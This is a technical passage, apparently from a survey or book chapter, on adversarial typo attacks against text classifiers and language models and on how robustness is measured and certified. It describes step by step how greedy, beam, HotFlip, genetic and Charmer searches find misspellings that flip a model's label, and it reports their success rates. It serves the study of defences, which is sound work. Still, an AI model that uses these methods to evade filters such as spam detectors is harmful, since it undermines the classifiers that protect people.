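Some scores are not additive but still allow a simple search with a guarantee. For a set S of words, let F(S) be the largest reduction in the margin that the attacker can achieve by editing only words in S. F is submodular if it has diminishing returns: whenever S is contained in T and word i is in neither,

F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T).

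A greedy search starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that increases F most, until it reaches the budget of m words. If F is submodular, the search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction. Lei and colleagues take this guarantee from a 1978 result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

For the proof, let G be the largest reduction possible with m words, S the words chosen so far, and F(S) the reduction they achieve. Adding all the words of the best set to S would bring the reduction to at least G. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those words to S on its own sum to at least G − F(S), so at least one word gains (G − F(S))/m or more. The greedy step picks the word with the largest gain, so it closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × G, which is less than G/e.

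A defender could also use the guarantee. If the greedy search reduces the margin by 1.0, no attack within the budget can reduce it by more than about 1.58. A sentence with an original margin of 2.0 is then safe from these attacks, but one with a margin of 1.3 might not be.

The "goood flim" example is not submodular. Being allowed to edit "film" alone gains the attacker nothing, because leaving it unchanged is better, but it adds 2 once the attacker can also edit "good". In a longer sentence, a greedy search could use its whole budget on words that give small gains alone and never try this pair.

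Lei and colleagues claim submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's largest response and takes a weighted sum of these responses. For this network, they assume that the windows do not overlap, that the weights in that sum are not negative, and that no replacement lowers any filter's response before the ReLU.

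These assumptions do not guarantee diminishing returns. Suppose a window has two words, each with one possible edit, and a filter computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding word is edited and 0 otherwise. Neither edit alone changes the response, but together they raise it from 0 to 1, so the second edit adds more than the first. The published proof treats the window as a single unit, although the attacker edits its words separately.

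The claim still fails for one-word windows if a word has several altered versions. Suppose three filters each have a final weight of 1 and give a response of 0 to every original word.

| Word | Responses of its altered versions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) |

Editing word 1 gains 2, and editing either word 2 or word 3 as well adds nothing. Editing all three gains 3, because words 2 and 3 supply the first two responses and word 1 can switch to its other version. Editing word 3 therefore adds nothing when only word 1 has been edited, but adds 1 when words 1 and 2 have both been edited. The theorem holds for one-word windows when each word has a single alternative, but a typo attacker has at least 77 alternatives for any word of three or more letters.

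The other network is recurrent, meaning that it reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. Its proof is sound but requires the state to be a single number, the weights to be positive, and the activation function to flatten as its input grows. A ReLU instead gets steeper at zero, and the common sigmoid and tanh functions flatten only for positive inputs. In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 512 hidden units and a convolutional network with three-word windows, so neither met the theorems' conditions.

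Current language models are even further from meeting these conditions. They have both positive and negative weights, their attention links distant words, and one edit can change the number of tokens. Greedy attacks often succeed against them, but the theorems don't guarantee that the edits these attacks find are close to the worst case.

Submodularity would also not solve the problem when every word may be edited. The guarantee concerns which words to edit, and without a budget the greedy search selects them all. The attacker must still find the best combination of spellings, which is needed to calculate F at all. For ten words with 182 versions each, calculating F once by brute force means checking 4.0 × 10²² sentences.

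## Checking every altered sentence, or a random sample

The simplest way to measure robust accuracy is to run the classifier on every member of B(x) and check whether it ever gives the wrong label. This method is exact and works for any classifier because it needs only the predictions. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, call robust accuracy "exhaustive accuracy".

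A check can stop at the first version the classifier gets wrong, so a sentence with many such versions may need only a few runs of the classifier. If there are none, the check has to run the classifier on every version, so more robust classifiers take longer to check.

### Where exhaustive checking stops

In 2019, Huang and colleagues checked small convolutional classifiers against a weak attacker. The attacker could only substitute characters, and each character had one allowed replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. The texts came from SST, the collection of film reviews behind SST-2, and AG News, a set of news articles to be classified by topic. The table shows the most runs that any test text needed. One row covers synonyms instead of typos.

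| Texts and type of edit | Up to one edit | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

The formula for edit budgets reproduces the counts for character edits. A text with 205 characters that each have one alternative has 1 + 205 + C(205,2) = 21,116 versions with up to two edits. Adding C(205,3) gives 1,436,026 versions with up to three. The longest AG News text, with 721 such characters, has about 62 million versions with up to three edits.

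Checking four edits on SST would take up to 73 million runs, about 50 times as many as checking three, so a computer 50 times as fast would extend the check by only one edit. If the attacker could change all 205 characters, there would be 2^205 versions, or about 5 × 10⁶¹.

The number of altered sentences grows faster when the attacker can choose from more edits. Zhang and colleagues counted 20,252,321,116 versions of one 300-character text when the attacker could delete up to four characters and replace one with a character from a neighbouring key. They had to restrict the attacker to make it possible to check every version. On AG News, character edits could fall only within the first 30 or 35 characters of a text. On SST-2, character edits could fall anywhere, but the attacker could make at most two, each of a different kind.

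### Run times for one edit and for two

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) lets the attacker delete any character, or insert or substitute any character that occurs in the dataset. Even with one edit per text, the largest perturbation sets had 33,742 members for SST-2 and 85,686 for AG News. Huang and colleagues had needed at most 206 runs for one edit on SST-2 and 722 on AG News.

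They timed the check on three versions of a small network for each dataset, using one Nvidia A100 processor.

| Dataset | Average time per text, one edit |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.3 to 4.2 seconds |
| AG News | 15 to 29 seconds |
| IMDB | 130 to 262 seconds |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 972 to 1,224 seconds |

The Fake-News check was so slow that it was run on only 50 texts. With two edits, checking ran out of time on all four datasets.

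If a text has N versions with one edit, it has about N²/2 with two. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the average SST-2 test sentence has 214 places for an edit and the longest has 489. The average sentence therefore has roughly 15,000 versions within one edit. Allowing a second edit multiplies the work by about 7,500, so a check that takes 2.3 seconds would take nearly five hours. Checking a thousand such sentences would take about 200 days. These times are for networks with a single convolutional layer, and each run of a large language model takes far longer.

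A text with more altered versions is not necessarily more vulnerable. In one set of models, the AG News texts that passed the one-edit check averaged 248 characters, and those that failed averaged 221. For SST-2, the averages were 110 and 93. Longer texts have more altered versions that could fool the model, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less to the meaning of a long text.

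### Errors that an attack missed

Checking every altered sentence, when possible, shows how many errors an attack misses. Huang and colleagues compared exhaustive checking with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions will harm its predictions most.

The classifiers were trained in four ways. Normal training used only the original sentences. Data augmentation added randomly altered versions, while adversarial training used HotFlip to find altered versions that the current model handled badly. Both of these methods gave the original and altered sentences equal weight. The fourth method, interval training, minimised a computed bound on the worst-case loss.

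Each cell gives standard accuracy, attack accuracy under HotFlip and robust accuracy from the exhaustive check, in per cent.

| Training | SST characters, three edits | AG News characters, two edits | SST synonyms, three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 |
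| Adversarial | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 |
| Interval | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |

On SST characters, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 25.8%, a gain of about 15 points, whereas the results under the HotFlip attack suggested a gain of 38. After adversarial training, accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9%, about four points below standard accuracy. Robust accuracy was much lower because 49% of the test sentences had a harmful version that HotFlip failed to find.

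Some of the missed errors were very simple. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters and 2,951 altered versions with up to three typos, of which only 26 change a single letter. HotFlip missed one of those 26, which replaced "seen" with "sern" and changed the predicted label from negative to positive.

The gap after adversarial training is probably large partly because HotFlip generated the attacks for both training and testing. Training rewards the model for handling the sentences that HotFlip picks, and the model can do this by making its gradients a worse guide to the harmful edits, even though those edits still fool it.

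The gap also grew with the size of the perturbation set. For normally trained models, attack accuracy exceeded robust accuracy by 26 points on SST characters, 10 on AG News and 1.5 on SST synonyms. The order was the same after adversarial training. Huang and colleagues note this pattern for the two SST settings, which use the same texts. AG News has different texts and a different task, so the size of the perturbation set may not fully explain why its gap differs.

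Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with other edits. They combined keyboard substitutions with swaps, deletions or insertions, which gave three attackers per dataset. On SST-2, models trained against HotFlip had attack accuracies between 64% and 70%, but robust accuracies between 33% and 38%. On AG News, where the attacker could reach only the start of each text, the two measures differed by at most 3.3 points.

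Accuracy under attack can also rank two defences wrongly. Against insertions and substitutions on SST-2, HotFlip training scored 70.4% under attack and random augmentation scored 57.0%, but the exhaustive check gave 33.4% for HotFlip training and 33.8% for random augmentation.

A better attack can come much closer to the exhaustive result than HotFlip did. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer, a character attack they had helped to develop. With one edit, its attack accuracy was within 0.2 points of the exhaustive result in all twelve comparisons. They could not make the same comparison for two edits because the exhaustive check did not finish.

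### How many random samples it takes to find an error

When B(x) is too large to list, a tester can draw sentences from it at random. Suppose a classifier errs whenever k particular words have particular spellings. If each of these words has 182 versions, a sentence drawn uniformly from B(x) has all k spellings with probability 182^−k.

The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − 182^−k)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3 × 182^k.

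| Words that need a particular spelling | Chance per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 182 | 544 |
| 2 | 1 in 33,124 | about 99,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6.0 million | about 18 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 3.3 billion |

In this calculation, the number of draws needed to find an error grows exponentially with the number of edits that must occur together, but does not depend on the length of the sentence. An error that depends on one word is as easy to find in a sentence of forty words as in one of four.

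Sampling works much better when many combinations cause errors. If a thousand pairs of spellings each caused an error, about 100 random draws would probably include one of them. Random testing can therefore expose a fragile classifier with few samples. It is least useful for a classifier with only a few errors left.

Uniform sampling also almost never tests lightly misspelt sentences. A 20-word sentence with 182 versions of each word has 3,620 versions with exactly one edit, out of 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ in total. If "sern" fooled a classifier only when all the other words were correct, uniform sampling would almost certainly miss the error. A tester can avoid this by first choosing how many words to edit and then choosing the words and spellings. For single edits, trying all 3,620 is easier still.

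Choosing edits at random is inefficient even when only one edit is allowed. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* compares editing sentences at random positions with first testing which positions affect a BERT classifier most. Testing positions first found more errors at every setting tried, from one candidate position to seventy, and added only about a quarter of a second per sentence.

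### What it means when a sample contains no errors

Suppose a tester draws n random versions of a sentence from B(x) and the classifier labels all of them correctly. Let p be the share of B(x) that the classifier gets wrong. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were above 3/n, this chance would be below 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the classifier is wrong on less than about 3/n of the set.

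After 3,000 clean samples, for example, the bound is 0.1%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the set, which makes sampling attractive for long texts. But for the 20-word sentence, 0.1% of the set is still 1.6 × 10⁴² sentences, and an attacker needs only one sentence that fools the model.

The tester would need about three times as many draws as B(x) has members to bring the bound below one sentence. Checking every member once would take fewer runs, because random draws repeat some members.

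The 3/n bound is useful to a company that wants to know how often careless typing causes errors, as long as the sampled typos resemble those its users make. The bound does not apply when someone chooses typos to cause an error.

### Training on random copies

Data augmentation uses random samples for training instead of testing. In 2020, Jones and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each sentence to BERT's training data. They tested the trained model on six tasks from GLUE, a standard language benchmark, against an attacker who could edit every word.

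Average accuracy under attack rose only from 6.6% to 12.2%, and standard accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose from 8.7% to 17.1%, but on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning, it fell from 10.0% to 1.0%. The attack tried only a few versions of each word, so robust accuracy was probably even lower than accuracy under attack.

Covering all 182 versions of a word takes about 1,050 random copies on average. If "movie" occurs in about 260 training sentences, four copies of each sentence would be enough. Covering every pair of spellings for two such words that occur together takes about 364,000 copies. Augmentation can therefore show a model most misspellings of common words, but only a tiny fraction of their combinations.

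A model might still learn to handle combinations it never saw. Jia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding four copies of each training text with random synonym substitutions. They attacked the models with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines altered texts and keeps the most harmful ones. On IMDB, the best augmented model had 35.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for the same type of network after normal training and 75.0% after certified training, which used interval bounds.

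Jia and colleagues varied the number of altered copies of each review from 1 to 64, but augmentation never reached high accuracy under attack. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible altered versions, so even 64 copies cover a negligible fraction of them.

The remaining errors are consistent with the arithmetic. After certified training, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas after data augmentation it could still cause errors by changing many words. These errors were also hard to predict from the augmented model's confidence. In 87% of the cases where the attack succeeded, the model had been more than 70% confident in the correct label for the original review, compared with 14% for the certified model.

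Augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB, where the reviews are much longer and an attacker can combine changes to many more words. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. For the simplest model, accuracy under attack was 40.5% after normal training, 68.5% after augmentation and 75.0% after certified training.

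The true robust accuracy of the augmented models is unknown. For the IMDB network that scored 35.2% under attack, interval bounds could prove only 0.3% of the reviews safe.

### Training on copies chosen by an attack

Adversarial training replaces the random copies with ones the model currently handles badly. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) divides the methods into two groups. White-box methods build the perturbations into the training objective of a specific model, and black-box methods train a general-purpose model on adversarial examples.

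Neither Jia and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues used adversarial training. Jia and colleagues considered it too slow, because it requires a search at every training step. Jones and colleagues could not use the strongest method, which searches for altered inputs with gradients, because BERT's tokeniser can split different misspellings of a word into different numbers of tokens. They also cited earlier findings that black-box methods improved little on random augmentation.

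In 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* reported a clear gain, at least for one edit, from training BERT on SST-2 with Charmer. Charmer is a black-box attack that searches by trying edits and does not need gradients.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Success rate of one-edit character attack | Success rate of word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
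| Against Charmer (characters) | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against TextGrad (words) | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against character edits cut the success of character attacks by about two thirds but lowered standard accuracy by five points. Training against either character edits or word replacement gave no protection against the other.

Charmer was used for both training and testing here, as HotFlip was in 2019. A large hidden gap seems less likely this time, because Charmer came so close to the exhaustive results when only one edit was allowed. However, those results were for small convolutional networks, and training a model against an attack can make the attack worse at finding the model's errors. The experiment also doesn't show how BERT would perform with an edit in every word.

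### Training on sampled typos in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on large language models still uses random typos. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were not reliably more robust to them than smaller ones, and that putting more worked examples in the prompt did not improve robustness.

Fine-tuning on noisy text helps. In 2026, Tao and colleagues trained about 0.5% of the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on noisy text. Accuracy on SST-2 rose by 5, 6 and 19 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and accuracy on clean text did not change. A smaller model in the same family gained 13 points on AG News at 30% noise.

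The benefit depends on the type of noise. Tao and colleagues also trained BERT to represent sentences as vectors, so that similar sentences get similar vectors. With 10% of characters corrupted, the model kept 52% of its performance on clean text after ordinary training and 59% after training with character noise. Character noise did not help with missing words, but a mixture of noise types helped with both missing words and corrupted characters.

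*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) applies the same idea to models for programming. It describes nine ways to alter the training data, three of which introduce typos, and compares training on one type of alteration with training on several. The test data are altered in the same ways.

These experiments measure performance on random errors, which can be more frequent than those in the attacks. If each character has a 30% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has 1.5 wrong characters on average, while the attacker in the main setting may make only one edit. Even so, gains against random errors may not carry over to edits chosen by an attacker. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, random copies improved BERT's average accuracy under attack by less than six points.

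## How guided attacks find harmful sentences

An attacker needs only one sentence in B(x) that the classifier gets wrong, while a defender has to rule out errors on every sentence in the set. An attack can therefore often succeed by searching a tiny part of the set, with no guarantee of finding the worst case. If the search fails on one message, a spammer can try another.

Most of these searches need a score that changes before the label does, such as the margin. If an edit lowers the margin without changing the label, the attacker can still tell that it is worth keeping.

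### Greedy search and beam search

A greedy search changes one word at a time and keeps the best result so far. On "the movie was miserable", a sweep from left to right has these steps:

1. Run the classifier on all 78 versions of "the", leaving the other words alone, and keep the version with the lowest margin.
2. With that version in place, try the 181 altered versions of "movie" and keep the best, or the original if none of them lowers the margin.
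3. Do the same with the 77 altered versions of "was" and then the 389 of "miserable".

The sweep runs the classifier at most 725 times. This is three fewer than the 728 spellings because each step after the first starts from a sentence the attacker has already scored. Checking every combination takes about 600,000 times as many runs.

A slower version tries every edit to every word, makes the most harmful one, and repeats this with the remaining words. Pruthi and colleagues used this search, which tends to need fewer edits than a sweep because it starts with the most damaging edit. An attacker can get some of this benefit with less computation by ranking the words first. Roth and colleagues describe one method, which deletes each word in turn, measures how much the model's loss changes, and then edits the most influential words first. The ranking takes one extra run of the model per word.

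Beam search keeps several candidates at each step instead of one. With a beam of width five, the attacker keeps the five most harmful versions of the sentence after editing "the", tries every version of "movie" in each, and again keeps the five most harmful. This helps the search find pairs like "goood flim", where neither edit helps the attack alone, as long as the first edit stays among the five.

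The table gives the largest number of classifier runs that each method needs. The second column of numbers assumes 182 versions of every word.

| Search | "the movie was miserable" | 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, left to right | 725 | 3,621 |
| Greedy, most harmful edit first | 1,291 to 2,331 | 38,011 |
| Beam of width five, left to right | 3,313 | 17,377 |
| Every altered sentence | 431,842,320 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ |

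The number of model runs needed for a sweep or a beam search grows in proportion to the number of words. Making the most harmful edit first takes more runs, but their number still grows only with the square of the sentence's length.

### Letter changes guided by the gradient

An attacker who can read the model's weights can avoid most of these runs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of every possible letter substitution at once from the model's gradient. Their classifier read text as individual characters. For each position i and each letter b, its input had an entry xᵢ(b) that was 1 if the text had that letter there and 0 otherwise. If J is the loss, which rises as the model does worse on the correct label, the estimated effect of replacing letter a with letter b is

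∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a).

Suppose that at the third letter of "seen", the derivative is 0.2 for "e" and 0.9 for "r". Changing the word to "sern" would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.7. An attacker can get these estimates for every letter at every position from one forward pass through the network, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives.

A text of 100 letters has 2,500 possible single-letter substitutions. With a beam of width ten, testing them all would take 25,000 forward passes per step, while HotFlip needs only ten forward and ten backward passes. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, because every later letter in the word shifts by one place.

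Like any linear approximation, the estimate can be wrong. Roth and colleagues think the loss is probably not close to linear in most cases, although the search usually succeeds anyway. Some attacks use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorted AG News texts into four topics. With substitutions alone, the attack succeeded on 98.16% of texts. When they also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network label a world news story as science and technology, with 95% confidence.

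HotFlip does not transfer directly to models such as BERT, where changing a letter can change the number of tokens, but it can still choose replacements for whole tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses HotFlip on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models and compares its replacements with random tokens at the same positions. This comparison separates the effect of the replacement from that of its position.

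### Genetic search

A genetic search starts with a population of altered sentences and improves it over many rounds. In each round, it scores every sentence and picks pairs of parents, favouring the most harmful. It then builds a new sentence from each pair, for example by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and randomly alters some of the new sentences.

This works well with a product set, because any mixture of two members of B(x) is also in B(x). But under an edit budget, two parents that each use the whole budget can produce a child that exceeds it.

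Jia and colleagues ran their synonym attack with a population of 60 altered texts for up to 40 rounds, so a full search scored roughly 2,400 texts or more. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took over three hours, or at least 11 seconds per review. They measured that time on a network trained to resist the attack, where most searches failed and so presumably ran for all 40 rounds.

The three types of normally trained network had between 6.9% and 9.6% accuracy under this attack, though one of them had classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly. Some successful attacks changed very few words. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than..." changed the predicted label from negative to positive. Another attack changed 15 words.

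### How far undefended models fall

Pruthi and colleagues tested each type of edit separately on BERT, which classified 90.3% of unaltered film reviews correctly.

| Edits the attacker may use | Accuracy with one edit | With two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Deletions | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Substitutions from neighbouring keys | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Insertions | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of these | 45.8% | 24.6% |

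Insertions did the most damage and give the attacker the most options, but the number of options explains only part of the result. A word like "movie" has only two possible swaps, yet a single swap in the whole review lowered BERT's score by 26 points.

Jones and colleagues allowed an edit in every word but searched only a small part of the resulting set, using a beam of width five. The attack tried four random edits for each short word and only deletions for longer words. On "the movie was miserable", it would try about 18 of the 724 altered spellings and run the classifier fewer than 100 times.

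This search lowered BERT's average accuracy on six tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. The highest accuracy under attack was 17.4%, for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and on two other tasks it was 0.7%. A program that always gave the same label would get about 50% on a balanced task with two labels, even under attack, because no typo could change its answer.

Rearranging letters was nearly as harmful. In another experiment, the attacker could put the interior letters of each word in any order but make no other changes. Although the search tried only five random orders per word, BERT's average accuracy fell to 15.7%.

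A perfect search might find more errors, but it could lower a figure of 6.6% by only 6.6 points.

### Charmer

Charmer, the attack introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, is a greedy search over single characters that needs only the model's scores. To choose each edit, it does the following:

1. List every place where an edit could go. A text of c characters has 2c + 1 such places: the characters themselves, the gaps between them, and the two ends.
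2. Put a space in each place in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and record how much this harms the prediction.
3. Keep the 20 places where the test did the most harm.
4. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet, as well as a deletion.
5. Make the most harmful edit. If the label is still correct, start again from the altered text.

The average SST-2 sentence has roughly 15,000 possible single edits. Charmer needs 214 runs to choose where to edit and about 1,400 to test the options there. For two edits, it needs around 3,200 runs, while checking every combination would take more than 100 million.

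The table shows how often Charmer succeeded on sentences that BERT had originally classified correctly. Charmer could make up to 20 edits on AG News and up to 10 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Success rate | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 100% | 1.47 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100% | 1.14 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 97.0% | 1.55 |
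| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 97.7% | 1.94 |
| AG News | Topic | 98.5% | 3.68 |

Charmer had more freedom here than the attacker in the main setting, because it could change the first letter of a word, insert spaces or punctuation, and edit the same word twice. In another, stricter test on SST-2, it could make only one edit per word, had to keep the first and last letters, could use only lowercase letters, and could not edit words shorter than four letters. It still succeeded on 96.65% of the sentences, with 1.86 edits on average.

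B(x) contains every altered sentence that those stricter rules allow. Since the model's standard accuracy was 92.4%, its robust accuracy when every word can be edited is at most about 3%. The attack averaged fewer than two edits per sentence, so it made almost no use of the exponentially many combinations.

### A near match with exhaustive checking

Charmer nearly matched the exhaustive one-edit check that Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran in 2025. For one set of AG News models, accuracy averaged 47.90% under Charmer and 47.87% under the exhaustive check. The averages cover three training runs, each tested on 1,000 texts, so the difference is one text in 3,000.

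With one edit, the attacker only has to pick the best item from a list. Charmer can miss an error only if its shortlist leaves out every place where an edit would cause one, and the near match shows that it rarely does. This one-edit comparison does not test whether choosing the best edit at each step comes close to the best combination of edits.

Even if the match held for two edits, it would still be weak evidence about large language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used networks with a single convolutional layer, which processes windows of five or ten characters and sums the results over the whole text. Two edits at least ten characters apart never share a window, so their effects on the margin add up, which makes greedy search unusually effective. In a model with attention, edits can interact at any distance, and the submodular guarantee for greedy search does not apply.

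High success rates against BERT do not show that greedy search is near-optimal, because even a crude search will probably find a harmful version of a sentence that has thousands of them. Search quality matters much more when harmful versions are rare. After adversarial training, for example, HotFlip missed errors on about half the film reviews. If every word may change, there are usually no exhaustive search results to compare against, so such misses are hard to detect.

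### Random typos in large language models

Recent studies of large language models mostly use random typos, probably in part because guided attacks need so many model runs. A greedy sweep over a 50-word arithmetic problem, with 182 versions of each word, would take about 9,000 runs, and the model might write out a full solution in each. The attacker also can't measure progress from a final answer that is only right or wrong, unless the model's probabilities are available.

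Accuracy under random typos still sets an upper limit on a model's robustness. If the typos don't change the correct answer, an attacker who picks the most harmful edits of the same kinds will lower accuracy at least as much as random typos do.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one random character, or swapped two neighbouring characters, in 10% of the words in each question. They averaged the results over four benchmarks covering reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, choosing the continuation of a text, and arithmetic.

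| Model | No typos | Neighbouring keys | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had larger losses when it reasoned at length before answering. Keyboard errors lowered its score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 points without.

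The arithmetic results probably overstate the harm done by misspelt words. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, swaps lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%, but Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers were the main source of failures. Swapping the digits of 12, for example, gives 21, which changes the problem and its answer.

The size of the effect also varied between the paper's experiments. In the main test, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a control experiment on 500 problems, typos in the same share of words lowered it only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

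Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem with numbers by leaving digits and number words intact, but accuracy on arithmetic still fell. With 70 typos per hundred words, the Qwen models' average accuracy over several languages dropped from around 40% to around 27%.

The models handled these imitations of human typos better than edits that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained many ordinary typos. An attacker can still use edits that ignore the layout.

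Harder tasks are not always more sensitive to typos. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as typos increased on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This may be because the models tested, some with a few billion parameters or fewer, had little accuracy to lose there.

The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) took questions that each model had answered correctly and put typos in up to 16 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. *LANTERN* found no clear link between size and robustness. Zhu and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters was less fragile than the small ones, but swaps still lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points.

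Typos cause similar losses in other writing systems. Korean groups its letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter can produce a different valid syllable or break the block apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four models fell steadily as such errors increased, and that larger models had the same weakness.

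Subword tokenisation is part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention went to the tokens of misspelt words. With swaps in 30% of words, the share reached 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. Reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, so the models apparently use the fragments to work out the intended word.

### Chosen typos in large language models

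Adding a few typos can also substantially reduce large language models' performance on reasoning tasks, according to 2024 work by Gan and colleagues cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026).

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tested a faster version of Charmer, which tries all characters at only one place per edit, on classification with Llama 2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences, with an average of 2.55 edits and about 1.5 seconds per sentence. When Zhu and colleagues instead put random keyboard errors in 10% of words, four newer open models of similar size lost between 7 and 12 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can handle most random typos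 and still fail on a few chosen ones.

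## Bounding the effect of all alterations at once

Interval bound propagation can prove that no sentence in B(x) causes an error without running the classifier on each one. It computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every internal value of the network, such that no sentence in B(x) can push the value outside them. If the correct label still has the highest score when the limits are least favourable to it, the classifier is right on all of B(x). In 2019, Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues adapted the method to text from image classification, where an attacker changes every pixel slightly.

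### A box around each word

Neural text classifiers usually turn each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let φ(w)ⱼ be the j-th number in the vector for the spelling w. For the i-th word of a sentence, the limits on that number are

ℓᵢⱼ = the minimum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in B(xᵢ)

uᵢⱼ = the maximum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in B(xᵢ).

The lowest and highest values of each coordinate across a word's versions define the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all their vectors. The attacker chooses each word's version independently, so one box per word covers every combination. For "the movie was miserable", four boxes computed from 728 vectors cover all 431,842,320 possible sentences.

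### Passing the limits through the network

The limits for each layer follow from those for the previous layer. Four rules cover most of the operations in classifiers from 2019. The first two came from work on images, and Jia and colleagues added the other two for text.

A linear layer computes a₁z₁ + … + a_m z_m + b with fixed weights. The result is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The limits are therefore centre − radius and centre + radius, where

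centre = a₁(ℓ₁ + u₁)/2 + … + a_m(ℓ_m + u_m)/2 + b

radius = |a₁|(u₁ − ℓ₁)/2 + … + |a_m|(u_m − ℓ_m)/2.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its limits are ReLU(ℓ) and ReLU(u). The same rule works for sigmoid and tanh.

The product of two uncertain values is smallest and largest when each value is at one of its limits, so the rule multiplies the limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. If one value lies in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies in [−4, 8].

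Softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights, gives word c its largest weight when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the other words).

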